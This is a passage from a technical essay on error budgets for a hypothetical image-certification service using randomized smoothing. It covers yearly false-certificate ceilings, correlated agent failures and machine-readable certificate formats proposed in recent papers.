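Suppose an engineer guesses that the chance of a day-long fault is 1 in 1,000 per year. Such a fault could falsify five million certificates, so it would add as many as 5,000 to the expected yearly number of false certificates. Sampling error adds at most 0.005. The limit for the fault is a million times larger, so the total would depend almost entirely on the engineer's guess, and publishing it would make that guess look like a measurement.

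Adding a backup doesn't give the operator a number for the error budget either, unless the operator knows how often both systems fail together. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* measured this for language-model agents. When two instances of the same model worked on a task in sequence, both failed on 90% of the tasks where at least one did. If each fails 5% of the time, they would both fail on 0.25% of tasks if their failures were independent, but with that much overlap they both fail on 4.7%. Using a different model for the second agent reduced the association significantly. Even if the backup runs different software, the operator shouldn't simply multiply the two failure probabilities.

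The operator therefore publishes the premises as an assumption:

We assume that every run used fresh Gaussian noise from a working generator, that the network we recorded is the network that ran, that certification and prediction used the same software environment, and that our log contains every run.

The full budget for the year is then:

| Line | Allowance | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Certification | 0.5% chance of any false certificate | 3.65 billion runs at an alpha of 1.4 × 10⁻¹² |
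| Prediction | 0.5% chance of any wrong class | 3.65 billion runs at an alpha of 1.4 × 10⁻¹² |
| Abstention by PREDICT | At least 146 million queries | 4% on ImageNet at a looser alpha, with 1,000 copies |
| Audit | Up to 0.03% of certificates with a detectable contradiction | 10,000 clean rechecks, 95% confidence |
| Common-cause failure | No number | Published assumption |

Only the first two lines of the budget can be added, and they total 1%. Both are limits on errors. The audit's 95% confidence does not belong in the sum because it concerns how much the audit could have missed.

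### Four claims the service could publish

All four claims depend on the published assumption. Three use the per-query budget, and the fourth, that every certificate is true, uses the yearly budget.

> For any photograph submitted before we draw the noise, our procedure has at most a 0.1% chance of issuing a false certificate.

The evidence for the claim is the radius theorem, the Clopper-Pearson bound and a record of the vote count. The claim covers a single run, and it is void if the attacker could predict the noise or if the network changed during the run. Saying "this certificate is 99.9% certain to be true" would overstate it because, as Voráček notes, confidence intervals give no guarantee for an individual estimate after the fact.

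> We will run our procedure at most 3.65 billion times this year. With 99.9% probability, it will issue no more than 3.66 million false certificates.

This guarantee rests on the binomial ceiling, which holds even when attackers choose the photographs. It lasts for one year or until the service exceeds the stated number of runs, whichever comes first. Reusing noise between photographs would void it. The daily ceiling of 10,310 false certificates has a 0.1% chance of failing on each day, so the chance that it fails at least once in 365 days can reach 31%. It would therefore be a mistake to promise that no day will exceed it. A ceiling that covers every day of the year with 99.9% probability would be about 10,460.

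> With at least 99% probability, every certificate we issue this year will be true.

The operator can support this claim with a log showing that no run used an alpha above 2.7 × 10⁻¹², or half that if the 1% also covers predictions. One unlogged retry beyond the planned total invalidates the calculation, and one common-cause failure can invalidate the claim. The operator can't say "We have never issued a false certificate", because the service has no way of knowing that. It is also easy to overlook the period the claim covers. If the operator publishes the same claim every January for ten years, the chance of at least one false certificate over the decade can be nearly 10%. Keeping that chance at 1% requires a single budget for all ten years.

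> We issued 1.83 billion certificates last year. With 99.9% confidence, at most 0.21% of them were false.

The operator can claim that at least 99.79% of the year's certificates are true only after the year has ended, because the 0.21% is the yearly ceiling on false certificates divided by the number of certificates in the log. An incomplete log voids the claim. The 0.21% applies to all customers together, so it would be an overstatement to say that "each customer's certificates are at least 99.79% true". If one customer sends a million photographs and only 1% are robust, up to about 9% of that customer's certificates could be false without noticeably changing the overall figure.

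The claim that every certificate is true is the most useful of the four, since it also covers every customer and every day. With 100,000 copies, it reduces the radius so little that the other claims are hardly worth publishing. A service with 1,000 copies may reasonably prefer the claim about the count or the share, as long as its customers can tolerate some false certificates.

### Certificates that software can read

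Customers who receive millions of certificates will process them automatically, so each radius must come with its conditions in a form that a program can check. Two 2026 proposals show different ways to do this, though neither was designed for image smoothing.

*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) proposes a Universal Assurance Card that accompanies each answer from a language-model system. The card has one of four verdicts: certified, partial, residue (only part of the answer passed the checks) or abstain. Its other fields include the model version, the sample count, an expiry time and any parts of the system that nobody verified. Each application applies its own policy to these fields. In the paper's illustrative policies, a medical application accepts cards up to 24 hours old, and a legal search tool accepts them up to seven days old.

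One field on the Card covers embeddings, the lists of numbers a search system uses to compare texts. An embedding should move less when someone rewords a text than when someone changes its meaning. With the stronger of two embedding models, this held for only 30% of 209 short questions but for all 64 longer paragraphs tested. The Card therefore reports the measured gap between the two movements for each text as "a per-call signal rather than as a deployment-wide guarantee". That is right for a property that varies so much between inputs, and a customer can use the gap to judge a single answer. But the Card has no field for an error probability, so nobody could add up a million cards to estimate how many answers might be wrong.

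The Card's built-in consistency check doesn't cover the expiry time, so an expired card can still have a valid "certified" verdict. The application's policy has to check for expiry separately. Koomullil has specified the Card but not yet built it into the accompanying software, and the example cards contain invented values.

*GenOS* (Priami, 2026) considers the whole workflow rather than a single answer. Its certificate covers a proposed replacement, such as a new prompt or model, in a system that writes code. The certificate lists an upper limit on the change in behaviour at each stage and adds these limits to bound the change in the final result. The probability that any of the statistical measurements is wrong is δ. The certificate also records whether the final check before the system accepts code is proven sound, has a known error limit, or has no support. The last option allows the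 certificate to disclose a common-cause weakness.

The Card lacks a joint δ, which is practical because the number of samples needed again grows only logarithmically with the number of pairs. Suppose each output falls into one of five classes, δ is 1%, and the operator wants to measure the differences between 100 pairs of prompts to within 5 percentage points. Priami's formula requires about 61,000 samples per prompt, rising to about 119,000 for ten million pairs.

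However, δ covers one certificate for one frozen version of the system. If the operator certifies 20 updates in a year at δ = 1% each, the chance that at least one certificate is based on a wrong measurement can be close to 20%. Priami's certificate does not include a total for this risk across updates, just as Koomullil's does not include a total for risk across answers.

Other proposals have useful features. The certificate in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) splits its alpha among three tests and specifies what to do if one fails, such as abstaining or falling back on another system. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) limits its failure bound to a declared range of inputs and requires a live check that detects inputs outside it. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* defines a certificate as a bound with its assumptions and scope, and the scope ends when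 the model changes. Its software issues the certificate with fewer assumptions unless the operator explicitly confirms that the stronger one applies, so a forgotten setting weakens the claim but doesn't make it false.

The hypothetical service would need two records. One would accompany each certificate and contain the class, radius, σ, vote count, alpha, model version and time of issue. The other would be a public ledger for the year, with the planned maximum number of runs, the number so far, the total alpha used, the audit results and the current status of each assumption. Each certificate's record would refer to its ledger entry. Without the ledger, a customer could check a certificate's arithmetic but couldn't tell whether it came from the only run on that photograph or from the one run in a thousand that succeeded by chance.
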